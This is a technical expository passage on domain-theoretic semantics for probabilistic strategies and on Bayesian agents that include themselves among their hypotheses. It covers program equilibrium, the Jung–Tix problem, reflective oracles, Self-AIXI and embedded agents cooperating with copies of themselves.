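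A strategy with outputs of this kind would have to return the same probability against every opponent. It already returns a definite probability, say 0.3, before reading anything about its opponent, and no other number in [0,1] counts as a more informative version of 0.3. The outputs therefore need an order in which a partial answer can become more precise.

One option is to use intervals of probabilities. An interval is below any interval it contains, so ⊥ is the whole interval [0,1], and single numbers are the most informative elements. Any ordinary continuous function on [0,1] extends to intervals by sending each interval to the set of values the function takes on it, and this extension is Scott-continuous.

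The navigation service's reaction function, R(ŷ) = 0.9 − 0.5ŷ, is a good case for this method. Starting from no information, the intervals run

0 to 1, 0.4 to 0.9, 0.45 to 0.7, 0.55 to 0.675, …

and each is half as wide as the one before. Their limit is the single number 0.6, the forecast that comes true. The contrarian's reaction, 1 − q, maps the interval from 0 to 1 onto itself. The iteration therefore never improves on ⊥, even though the exact value ½ is also a fixed point. Because R is a contraction, it narrows the intervals until one number remains. The function 1 − q preserves all distances and narrows nothing.

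### Leaving some probability undecided

Another option is to let the probabilities of the two actions add up to less than 1. A subprobability is then a pair (c, d) with c + d ≤ 1, where c is the probability of having cooperated and d is the probability of having defected. The rest, 1 − c − d, is the probability of ⊥. The pair (c, d) is below (c′, d′) if c ≤ c′ and d ≤ d′, so information increases when probability moves from ⊥ to an action.

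With two actions, subprobabilities carry the same information as intervals. If a program has cooperated with probability 0.3 and defected with probability 0.5, its final probability of cooperating lies between 0.3 and 0.5. In general, a pair (c, d), where c is the probability of having cooperated and d of having defected, corresponds to the interval from c to 1 − d. Eisenstat's totalizing procedure produced such pairs at every round of its search.

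Now suppose that two copying agents each cooperate outright with probability 0.1 and otherwise copy the other. If c is the probability that each cooperates, then

c = 0.1 + 0.9c.

Neither ever defects outright, so d stays at 0. Next, take a contrarian that predicts itself by running its own code. With probability 0.1 it tosses a fair coin to choose its action, and otherwise it does the opposite of what its simulated copy does. Its probabilities satisfy

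c = 0.05 + 0.9d and d = 0.05 + 0.9c.

Starting both calculations from ⊥ gives the following results.

| Round | Copying agents: cooperate | Contrarian: cooperate | Contrarian: defect | Undecided in both cases |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| 1 | 0.1 | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.9 |
| 2 | 0.19 | 0.095 | 0.095 | 0.81 |
| 3 | 0.271 | 0.1355 | 0.1355 | 0.729 |
| Limit | 1 | ½ | ½ | 0 |

The copying agents end up certain to cooperate, and the contrarian ends up cooperating with probability one half, the value that a reflective oracle gives it. In each round, nine tenths of the undecided probability remains undecided, so it shrinks to zero in the limit. The factor of 0.9 also makes each calculation a contraction, so there is only one fixed point.

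The outright choices determine the result however rare they are. If their probability were one in a million instead of 0.1, the copying agents would still be certain to cooperate, but they would need far more rounds. If it were exactly 0, they would never act. If one agent cooperates outright with probability 0.1 and the other defects outright with probability 0.1, the first ends up cooperating with probability 10/19 and the second with probability 9/19.

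### Copying with a small chance of stopping

ε-grounded FairBot cooperates outright with a small probability ε and otherwise runs its opponent and copies the result. Oesterheld (2018) proposed it in *Robust program equilibrium* and compared it to tit for tat, the strategy for repeated games that cooperates in the first round and then copies the opponent's previous move. The innermost simulation corresponds to the first round. The program only needs to run its opponent, so it also works when the opponent's code is too complicated to prove anything about.

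An ε-grounded FairBot also gives its opponent a reason to cooperate. Suppose each player gets 3 if both cooperate and 1 if both defect, while a player who defects against a cooperator gets 4 and leaves the other with 0. A player always gains 1 by defecting and 3 from the other player's cooperation. An opponent that switches from defecting to cooperating loses 1 but raises the FairBot's probability of cooperating by 1 − ε, which is worth 3(1 − ε). Cooperating is therefore at least as good as defecting when ε is at most 2/3, the bound Oesterheld gives for two of these programs to be in equilibrium.

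The same note proves that ε-grounded FairBot and the original FairBot cooperate with each other. If FairBot cooperates, the ε-grounded program certainly does, since it either cooperates outright or copies FairBot. If there is a proof that the ε-grounded program cooperates, FairBot cooperates, and therefore the ε-grounded program does too. By Löb's theorem, such a proof exists, so both programs cooperate.

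Two such programs stop with probability 1. Each run leads to another with probability 1 − ε, so with ε = 0.1 a game takes ten runs on average. With more players, the simulations can multiply. Suppose three programs each cooperate outright with probability 0.1, and otherwise simulate both of the others and cooperate if both do. Then

c = 0.1 + 0.9c².

Starting from 0, the values are 0.1, 0.109, about 0.1107 and so on, approaching 1/9. The equation has another solution, c = 1, but the programs don't reach it, because with probability 8/9 they keep starting new simulations and never finish. They would be certain to finish only if ε were at least one half. The least fixed point gives the right prediction here, whereas a reflective oracle could consistently assign these programs a probability of 1.

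Cooper and colleagues prevent this by giving the programs a shared sequence of random numbers. Each program counts how many numbers come before the first one below ε. If the count is 0, it acts at once. Otherwise it simulates all the programs with numbers removed from the front of the sequence, which lowers their counts. No chain of simulations can then be longer than the original count. With shared randomness, these programs can reach in equilibrium any achievable payoffs that give each player more than the others could limit that player to. Cooper and colleagues prove that without shared randomness, programs that rely on simulation cannot reach all the equilibria that programs comparing texts can.

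### Distributions over strategies

So far only the actions are random. An agent may also be uncertain which strategy its opponent has, in which case it has to respond to a probability distribution over strategies. Writing Δ(D) for a domain of probability distributions on a domain D, the equations become

A ≅ [Δ(B) → Δ(V)] and B ≅ [Δ(A) → Δ(V)].

Claire Jones and Gordon Plotkin introduced a suitable Δ, the probabilistic powerdomain, in 1989. Its elements, called continuous valuations, give probabilities only to open sets. An open set represents something that one could observe in finite time, such as "the log begins with ch". A valuation μ assigns a number from 0 to 1 to each open set, with larger numbers for larger sets, so that

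- μ(∅) = 0,
- μ(U) + μ(W) = μ(U ∪ W) + μ(U ∩ W), and
- if an open set is the union of a directed family of open sets, its probability is the limit of theirs.

One valuation is below another if it gives no open set a higher probability than the other does. In V, the sets {coast} and {highway} are open, but {⊥} is not, since no one can observe that a computation will never finish. A valuation on V with total probability 1 is therefore a subprobability on the two roads, with the remaining probability on ⊥.

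*Probabilistic Powerdomains of Pointed FS-Domains Are FS-Domains* (Xi, Shen and Zhao, 2026) shows that, for valuations concentrated on finitely many elements, one is below another exactly when the first can be turned into the second in finitely many steps, each of which moves some probability up to a more informative element or adds new probability. For example, suppose Ann gives probability ½ to Bob's log being c and ½ to its being h. If she then learns more about what he does after a first day on the coast, she might move 0.3 from c to cc and 0.2 from c to ch.

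### The Jung–Tix problem

Combining the probabilistic powerdomain freely with function spaces requires a class of domains closed under both constructions. Such a class is hard to find among *continuous* domains, in which each element x is the limit of the elements way below it. An element u is way below x if every directed set whose limit is at or above x has a member at or above u. The probabilistic powerdomain of a continuous domain is always continuous, but the function space of two continuous domains may not be.

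A narrower class might satisfy both requirements. One candidate was the class of retracts of bifinite domains (bilimits of finite domains). In *The Troublesome Probabilistic Powerdomain*, Jung and Tix (1998) found a counterexample to a published proof that this class contains its own probabilistic powerdomains. The question of whether any suitable class of continuous domains exists became known as the Jung–Tix problem. *QRB-Domains and the Probabilistic Powerdomain* (2012) relaxed the continuity requirement and found a well-behaved class that contains its own probabilistic powerdomains but not all its function spaces.

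The problem remained open until August 2026, when Chen, Kou and Lyu published a solution in *Finite-valuation approximable structures*. They had already shown that the retracts of bifinite domains do not solve it. Their solution is a class of domains built from the probabilistic powerdomains of finite ordered sets. A domain belongs to the class if its identity function is the limit of a rising sequence of functions, each of which passes through one of these powerdomains. The class contains the function spaces and probabilistic powerdomains of its members.

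In October, Xi and colleagues proved that a much larger class, the FS-domains with a least element, also contains its own probabilistic powerdomains. Achim Jung had shown long before that this class contains its function spaces, so it solves the problem as well. In an FS-domain, the identity is the limit of a directed set of functions f, each of which has a finite set M of checkpoints. For every x, some m in M satisfies

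f(x) ⊑ m ⊑ x.

The numbers from 0 to 1 in their usual order are an example. Let f subtract 0.1 from each number, with 0 in place of negative results, and let M contain the multiples of 0.1. If x is 0.47, then f(x) is 0.37, and 0.4, which is in M, lies between them. Smaller steps bring f closer to the identity.

Probability distributions are harder to approximate in this way. Xi and colleagues divide the domain into finitely many regions and reduce the probability in each by multiplying it by a factor that depends on how much probability lies in that region or above it. When probability moves up into a region with less probability at or above it, the factor is smaller. The approximation could then lose probability even though the input has become more informative, so the function would not preserve the order. To compensate, they place extra probability on a fixed element for each region and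 show that this extra probability grows by at least the amount lost.

### Semantics without a solution

Many uses of probabilistic programs never depended on the Jung–Tix problem. As *A Domain-Theoretic Approach to Statistical Programming Languages* (2021) explains, the class of all directed-complete partial orders (domains that may lack a least element) contains its function spaces and probabilistic powerdomains. The talk *Is there any trouble with the probabilistic powerdomain monad?* (2024) answers "In short, no." The probabilistic powerdomain also meets Smyth and Plotkin's condition for their method, so the equations for strategies that respond to distributions had solutions before 2026.

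The usual proof that the order of two independent random choices makes no difference relies on continuity, although the 2021 paper avoids needing it by using a restricted kind of valuation. Continuity also ensures that an agent that stores only finite approximations of strategies can approximate any strategy in the space arbitrarily closely. Solutions of the strategy equations can now have continuity, because a bilimit of FS-domains is again an FS-domain.

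Other researchers changed the notion of randomness instead. A quasi-Borel space specifies which functions from the real numbers count as its random elements, with the real number treated as the source of randomness. A random function is then a rule that takes a random number and an input and returns an output, so the approach also works for function spaces. Quasi-Borel predomains add an information order, and Chen and colleagues list them among the existing models for languages that combine recursion, functions of functions and continuous distributions. Pietro Di Gianantonio and Abbas Edalat similarly replace valuations with random variables. Two random variables can have the same distribution but depend on the source of randomness in different ways, so such a model distinguishes two agents that toss separate coins from two that share one.

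## Bayesian agents that include themselves among their hypotheses, 1993–2026

A space of strategies can contain a response to every probability distribution over an opponent's strategies and still not determine which distribution a player should start with or how experience should change it. Bayesian players start with a prior, which gives some probability to each strategy they consider possible, and update it after every round. In 1993 the economists Ehud Kalai and Ehud Lehrer studied Bayesian players who repeat the same game forever. Each player knows their own payoffs, sees everyone's past actions and plays a best response to their current beliefs. Kalai and Lehrer proved that play eventually comes close to a Nash equilibrium if every prior contains a "grain of truth", meaning that it gives positive probability, however small, to the strategies the others actually use.

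This is hard to arrange because the players' actual strategies are best responses to their priors. A class of strategies that serves as every player's list of hypotheses must therefore contain best responses to priors over the class itself. Finding a large class with this property is the grain-of-truth problem.

### How a small prior probability leads to accurate predictions

Suppose Bob's strategy is deterministic and Ann's prior gives it probability 1/1,024. Her prior then gives at least that probability to the whole sequence of moves Bob makes, because his strategy produces all of them. The probability of the sequence is the product of the probabilities she gave to each move just before he made it. Every round in which she gave his move a probability of one half or less at least halves this product. Ten halvings bring it down to 1/1,024, and it can't go lower, so there can be at most ten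 such rounds, however long the game lasts.

Bob may be learning and changing his behavior throughout. Meulemans and colleagues stress this advantage because standard reinforcement learning assumes that the environment stays the same, which is false when the environment contains other learners.

Kalai and Lehrer gave a small example of a class that works, which Wyeth and colleagues retell. In a repeated prisoner's dilemma, each strategy in the class cooperates until some chosen round, or until anyone defects, and then defects forever. If Ann's prior over the other player Bob's strategies covers only this class, she expects him to defect forever after any defection, so she should do the same. Her only other decision is when to defect if nobody has yet. If she thinks Bob will very likely start in round 20, she may want to start in round 19. Whatever she decides, her strategy is in the class.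 But the class covers very few ways of playing, and only one game.

The class of all strategies contains every best response, but it is uncountable, so no prior can give each of its members positive probability.

### Why computable strategies are not enough

Only countably many strategies are computable, and they include nearly everything anyone would think of playing. But the best response to a prior over these strategies may not be computable, as Matching Pennies shows. Suppose Ann wins when the choices match, cares only about the current round, and has a prior that gives positive probability to every computable strategy.

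If a program could compute Ann's best response, Bob could use a program that runs hers on the game so far to predict her next move and then plays the opposite side. Bob's strategy would be computable, so Ann's prior would include it. In all but finitely many rounds she would give his actual move a probability above one half, and her best response would be to match it. But she would never match it, because Bob's program always plays the opposite of her move. So no program computes Ann's best response, and Bob's list of computable hypotheses leaves out the strategy she uses. Letting her program toss coins would not change this, because Bob's program could calculate the probabilities of her moves closely enough to find which side her program favored.

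AIXI has the same problem, because its hypotheses do not include any environment that contains a second AIXI.

Meulemans and colleagues explain why adding the missing strategy to the class leads to a loop. If Bob adds Ann's strategy to his hypotheses, his beliefs change, and so does his best response. Ann then has to add Bob's new strategy, which changes her own, and so on. The class has to be a fixed point of this process.

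John Nachbar proved in 1997, and again in more general form in 2005, that no class can meet a list of natural requirements. His theorem covers games like Matching Pennies, in which no action is always at least as good as the others. As Wyeth and colleagues state it, no class of strategies has all four of these properties:

- Players learn to predict one another.
- Simple changes to a strategy, such as swapping the names of two actions, never lead out of the class.
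- For every randomizing strategy, the class contains a deterministic one that only takes actions to which the randomizing strategy gives more than some fixed positive probability.
- Every player always has an almost-best response in the class.

Dean Foster and Peyton Young found another obstacle in 2001. They changed each payoff by a small random amount drawn from a continuous distribution. In Matching Pennies, a rational player randomizes only when heads and tails have exactly the same expected payoff. After the change, this happens with probability zero, so the players never randomize. But if Ann could predict Bob's definite choice and Bob could predict hers, one of them would be choosing to lose. So the players either fail to learn to predict each other or fail to act on what they believe.

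### A class that contains its own best responses

In 2016 Leike and colleagues solved the problem by using the class of policies that programs can compute with a reflective oracle. To show that this class contains its own best responses, one has to show that programs with the oracle can list its members, average over them and find the best action.

The oracle completes the output probabilities of programs that may never stop, so every program yields a complete policy. A list of all programs is therefore a list of the whole class, as in Eisenstat's theorem.

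Averaging is simple if the prior's weights add up to 1 and a program can calculate them to any precision. The weights in the priors used for AIXI add up to less than 1, and a program can only approximate them from below. Predicting the next move means dividing one such number by another, and the ratio of two rising estimates may rise or fall. Wyeth and colleagues handle this with a program that has access to its own source code. It approximates the numerator from below and gets the denominator by querying the oracle about the program itself. The result may differ from the true average, but it gives every sequence of moves at least as much probability as each policy's weighted share, which is enough for the argument about Ann's ten bad rounds.

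To choose an action, the program estimates each one's value by looking a fixed number of rounds ahead. Later rewards count for less and less, so their total can be bounded and the error made arbitrarily small by looking further ahead. Estimates alone can never establish that two actions are exactly equal in value, so the program compares them with a single oracle query, as Ann did when she chose between two roads. If the actions tie, the oracle may answer at random. The class therefore contains a Bayes-optimal policy for every prior whose weights a program can approximate from below.

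Bob's contrarian program is also in this class, and Ann's prior covers it. Whenever she strictly prefers one side, he can find out which and play the other, a move to which she gave a probability below one half. This can happen only finitely often, so in all other rounds Ann must be exactly indifferent. According to Wyeth and colleagues, the oracle can make her indifferent through the outputs it assigns to programs that never stop, because those outputs affect her average.

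Foster and Young's argument does not apply because payoffs here must be computable, and a number drawn from a continuous distribution almost never is. Nachbar's theorem does not apply because the class lacks his third property. A counterexample is the policy that, in round t, does the opposite of what program number t is more likely to do. Every deterministic policy in the class is program number t for some t, and in round t it takes an action that the opposing policy takes with probability zero.

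### Known games and unknown games

The 2016 paper concentrated on players who do not know which game they are playing. It suggested, without proof, that the class also met Kalai and Lehrer's conditions for known games. Wyeth and colleagues supply the proof, so there are now two convergence theorems.

| | Known repeated game | Unknown game |
|---|---|---|
| What players know | their own payoffs, which are computable, and everyone's past actions | only their own actions, observations and rewards |
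| How they choose | best response to a prior over the whole class | a policy whose expected shortfall from the optimal policy approaches 0 in every environment in the class |
| Result, for any ε > 0 | with probability 1, play eventually stays ε-close to that of an ε-Nash equilibrium | the probability that each player is within ε of a best response approaches 1 |

In an ε-Nash equilibrium, no player can gain more than ε by changing strategy. The first theorem assumes that players treat one another's strategies as independent. It does not require players to know that the others are Bayesian.

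Bayes-optimal play is not enough in unknown games, because a player may wrongly believe that trying something new would be a disaster and so never try it. The second theorem therefore uses players who explore more, for instance by Thompson sampling. A player using Thompson sampling picks an environment at random according to its current beliefs, acts as if that environment were certainly true until later rewards matter relatively little, and then picks again. A program with the oracle can do this if the prior's weights add up to 1 and the program can calculate them to any precision. The players need not know at the start that other players exist.

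Wyeth and colleagues also prove that every computable game has a Nash equilibrium whose strategies all belong to the class. Kleene's recursion theorem allows the players' programs to refer to their own and one another's source code. Each strategy remains a best response even after moves that never occur in equilibrium.

With a suitable oracle, all these strategies are limit-computable, and one fixed set of Thompson-sampling strategies works for every computable game. But limit-computable estimates have no known margin of error, so this result does not give a player a usable strategy by any particular deadline.

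The theorems also require all players to use the same reflective oracle. Wyeth and colleagues find this assumption hard to justify for players in general, but suggest it might be reasonable for members of a common culture or parts of a single mind. The assumption is easier to defend for an agent that predicts itself, because it can use one oracle for both its own behavior and its environment.

Catt and colleagues proposed such an agent, Self-AIXI, in 2023. It learns to predict its own future actions and picks the action that looks best if it then continues as predicted, instead of planning far ahead. Their analysis assumed that the agent's actual policy was among its hypotheses about itself, but they did not construct a class of policies that satisfies this assumption. Wyeth and colleagues show that the policies computable with a reflective oracle form such a class. Self-AIXI still keeps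 its beliefs about itself separate from its beliefs about the environment, so learning about one does not change its beliefs about the other.

### Hypotheses about whole universes

Meulemans and colleagues remove this separation. Each of their agent's hypotheses is a universe, which gives a probability to every sequence of alternating actions and percepts, where a percept is an observation together with a reward. The agent averages over universes to get a mixture, ρ. This mixture gives probabilities for the agent's own next action, given the history so far. They call these probabilities the self-model. The mixture also gives probabilities for the next percept, given the history and the action.

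After acting, the agent updates its beliefs on the action as well as the percept. Suppose Ann considers two universes equally likely. Because she and Bob have the same design, both take the coast road in one and both take the highway in the other. If she takes the coast road, she rules out the second universe and expects to meet Bob on the coast road. If her beliefs about herself and Bob were separate, she would still think him equally likely to be on either road.

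Meulemans and colleagues measure this connection between an agent and its environment. If a universe combines policy π with environment ν, its degree of functional similarity is

log [w(π, ν) / (w(π) w(ν))],

where w(π, ν) is the prior probability of the combination, and w(π) and w(ν) are those of its two parts. In Ann's case, each of the three probabilities is ½, so the degree is log 2, or one bit. If it is zero for every universe, the agent behaves exactly like one with separate beliefs. On average over the prior, joint beliefs never predict worse than separate ones. Meulemans and colleagues also prove that a prior that favors universes with short programs always contains some similarity, since a program for two agents of the same design can use the same code twice.

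Meulemans and colleagues have an agent with this kind of mixture choose actions by evidential decision theory, in which it asks what it would expect if it learned that it had taken an action. The agents that Fallenstein and colleagues built with reflective oracles use causal decision theory and ask only what the action would cause. Meulemans and colleagues say they chose evidential decision theory because it makes new kinds of cooperation possible and because it suits current AI models, which estimate conditional probabilities and cannot easily represent interventions.

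An *embedded best response* is a policy with the highest expected total reward when percepts come from ρ and actions come from the policy. If the true universe has positive prior probability, the agent's predictions of its percepts and its own actions converge to the truth. Unusually, the truth depends on the prior, because changing the prior can change the agent's policy and therefore the universe it has to predict.

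### Two copies that do not know they are copies

One of Meulemans and colleagues' examples is a repeated prisoner's dilemma between two identical agents. Each gets 2 if both cooperate and 1 if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets 3 and the other gets 0. The agents remember earlier rounds but care only about the current one.

Each agent's prior gives probability α to the hypothesis that its opponent is an exact copy. Otherwise, the opponent's policy is an independent draw from the same list of deterministic policies. Let mₖ be the prior probability that a policy from the list defects for the first k rounds against an opponent that does the same. After k rounds of mutual defection, the copy hypothesis has weight αmₖ, since one policy accounts for both players' moves. The alternative has weight (1 − α)mₖ², since it takes two policies. The probability that the opponent is a copy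 is therefore

β = α / (α + (1 − α)mₖ).

If the opponent is a copy, cooperating earns 2 and defecting earns 1. If it isn't, defecting earns 1 more than cooperating, whatever the opponent does. So cooperating is better exactly when β is above one half, or equivalently when α > mₖ/(1 + mₖ).

As an illustration, let α be 0.25 and let mₖ be 0.2 + 0.8/2ᵏ.

| Rounds of mutual defection so far | mₖ | Probability that the opponent is a copy | Best action |
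|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 0.25 | defect |
| 1 | 0.6 | 0.36 | defect |
| 2 | 0.4 | 0.45 | defect |
| 3 | 0.3 | 0.53 | cooperate |

The agents defect three times and then cooperate forever, because each round of identical actions raises the probability they assign to being copies. As k increases, mₖ falls towards 0.2 and the threshold for α falls towards 1/6. If α is 1/6 or less, the agents never start cooperating, even though they are identical. An opponent that acts like a copy for a while can exploit a cooperating agent only once, because the first difference between their actions rules out the copy hypothesis and the agent then defects forever.

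Meulemans and colleagues argue for a large α on grounds of simplicity, because the description of a universe with two identical agents is roughly half as long as that of a universe with two different agents of similar complexity. This is a reason to choose a particular prior, but it does not show that agents will generally cooperate.

They also show that an agent with beliefs only about its environment can cooperate if its prior gives probability α to an environment that copies its current action. The threshold is the same, but this agent believes that its cooperation causes the other player's, which is false because both players move at the same time. The embedded agent cooperates without this false belief, and its similarity to the other player gives it a better reason for its prior.

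### Actions the agent is sure it will not take

Meulemans and colleagues introduce the *subjective embedded equilibrium*, in which each of these agents follows a policy that is a best response to its beliefs about the whole universe, and those beliefs agree with what actually happens. They prove that embedded agents in a repeated game come arbitrarily close to such an equilibrium if their priors contain a grain of truth and give every possible history some probability. Mutual cooperation can be a subjective embedded equilibrium even in a prisoner's dilemma played only once, where it is never a Nash equilibrium.

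Two agents in the cooperative equilibrium are certain that both will cooperate. Cooperating is a best response only if it is at least as good as defecting, so their beliefs must also cover what would follow from defecting. The usual formula for a conditional probability would divide by the probability of defecting, which is zero. Meulemans and colleagues instead take the limit of a sequence of beliefs in which defecting has a positive probability that shrinks to zero, and the resulting conditional probability depends on the sequence chosen.

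| What has the small probability | What defecting would imply in the limit | Best action |
|---|---|---|
| Both agents defect | the other agent defects, for a payoff of 1 | cooperate, for a payoff of 2 |
| Only this agent defects | the other agent cooperates, for a payoff of 3 | defect |

Both sequences have the same limit, in which mutual cooperation is certain, so no observation of cooperative play can favor one over the other.

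In a stricter concept, the *embedded equilibrium*, all agents use the same distribution over universes to evaluate actions that nobody takes. This distribution comes from outside the agents and represents facts such as kinship or shared design. Play in a repeated game comes close to an embedded equilibrium if all the agents start with the same mixture.

Giving every action a positive probability makes the calculation possible, but the answer can still be wrong. Suppose Ann gives probability 0.99 to a universe in which she takes the highway and the coast road is dry. She gives probability 0.01 to another in which a fault in her navigation sends her to the coast road, which is flooded. If she conditions on taking the coast road, she becomes certain that she is in the second universe, so she expects a flood that she otherwise considers very unlikely. She therefore takes the highway and doesn't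 find out whether the coast road is flooded. Adding a third universe with a tiny probability, in which she chooses at random, hardly changes what she expects on the coast road.

The problem is worse when agents also have to learn their rewards. Meulemans and colleagues prove that any deterministic policies, in any environment, form a subjective embedded equilibrium if the agents have suitable beliefs about the actions they don't take. For example, an agent that always takes a $5 bill and believes that reaching for the $10 would leave it with nothing never sees evidence against this belief. Demski and Garrabrant's agent made the same mistake through a proof. Embedded agents share this weakness with agents that have beliefs only about their environment. Thompson sampling helps the latter by making them explore, but Meulemans and colleagues leave extending it to joint beliefs for future work.

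### What the agent learns about itself

The self-model predicts what the agent does but does not necessarily show how the agent works. A universe is a set of probabilities for actions and percepts, and Meulemans and colleagues add the weights of all programs that generate the same probabilities. Two designs that always produce the same actions and percepts therefore count as one hypothesis. The agent can learn about its own mechanism only if the mechanism affects what it does or sees, for instance when a camera shows the agent its own circuits.

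An agent that plans with an embedded best response doesn't use what it has learned about its own future actions when it evaluates them, because the calculation replaces the self-model with the policy under consideration. If the agent has learned that a fault will force it onto the highway tomorrow, it still makes plans that involve taking the coast road that day.

Meulemans and colleagues also define agents that do rely on the self-model. Like Self-AIXI, a one-step planner compares its possible next actions, assuming it will then act as the self-model predicts. Other versions plan several steps ahead before relying on the self-model. As the self-model learns that the agent keeps choosing improvements, it also predicts later improvements, so one might expect even one-step planning to become equivalent to unlimited planning.

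This expectation is wrong in general. For any fixed number of planning steps, Meulemans and colleagues construct a computable environment and a simplicity-based prior with which the agent never converges to an embedded best response, even though its predictions converge to the truth. The result also covers Self-AIXI and refutes a conjecture of Catt and colleagues. An agent that keeps increasing its number of planning steps avoids the problem.

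### From the theorems to a working agent

To give their agents a grain of truth, Meulemans and colleagues need a class of universes that includes all computable ones and those that contain the agents themselves. Reflective oracles provide one such class. The agents' policies are computable with the oracle, so a universe that combines them with a computable environment is also in the class.

Meulemans and colleagues also introduce an alternative, the *reflective universal inductor*, a mixture over programs that can query an oracle about the mixture's own predictions, for example whether it assigns probability above 0.7 to the next bit being 1. A fixed-point proof shows that a consistent mixture of this kind exists, but it is not clear whether it is unique.

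| | Reflective oracle | Reflective universal inductor |
|---|---|---|
| Queries concern | the output of any program | the predictions of one mixture |
| Probability that a program never gives an output | the oracle assigns it to actual outputs | the mixture leaves it out |
| Priors | may differ between agents | the same for all agents |
| Queries for each output bit | no limit | a limit that the program sets before its first query |
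| Planning | unlimited | approximate, over a finite but growing number of steps |

In the second column, the probability that no further output comes can have a meaning. Meulemans and colleagues interpret it as the chance that the universe, including the agent, ceases to exist. A reflective oracle would replace this missing probability with a prediction of further actions and percepts.

Neither construction can run on a real computer, because each agent needs the oracle and also weights based on the length of the shortest program for each universe, which no program can compute in general. Meulemans and colleagues support the framework with proofs and worked examples, not experiments. They regard their agents as idealized versions of AI systems built on models that predict sequences of actions and observations. But the convergence theorems apply only if a model assigns positive probability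 to a universe that contains the model itself, and a trained model is not guaranteed to do so.

Small cases don't always need an oracle. In the prisoner's dilemma between copies, an agent's best response is either to defect forever or to defect for a certain number of rounds and then cooperate. The agents already consider both kinds of policy, so their priors contain a grain of truth. As in Kalai and Lehrer's example, this works because the game and the prior are simple enough that the best responses stay within the class of policies considered.
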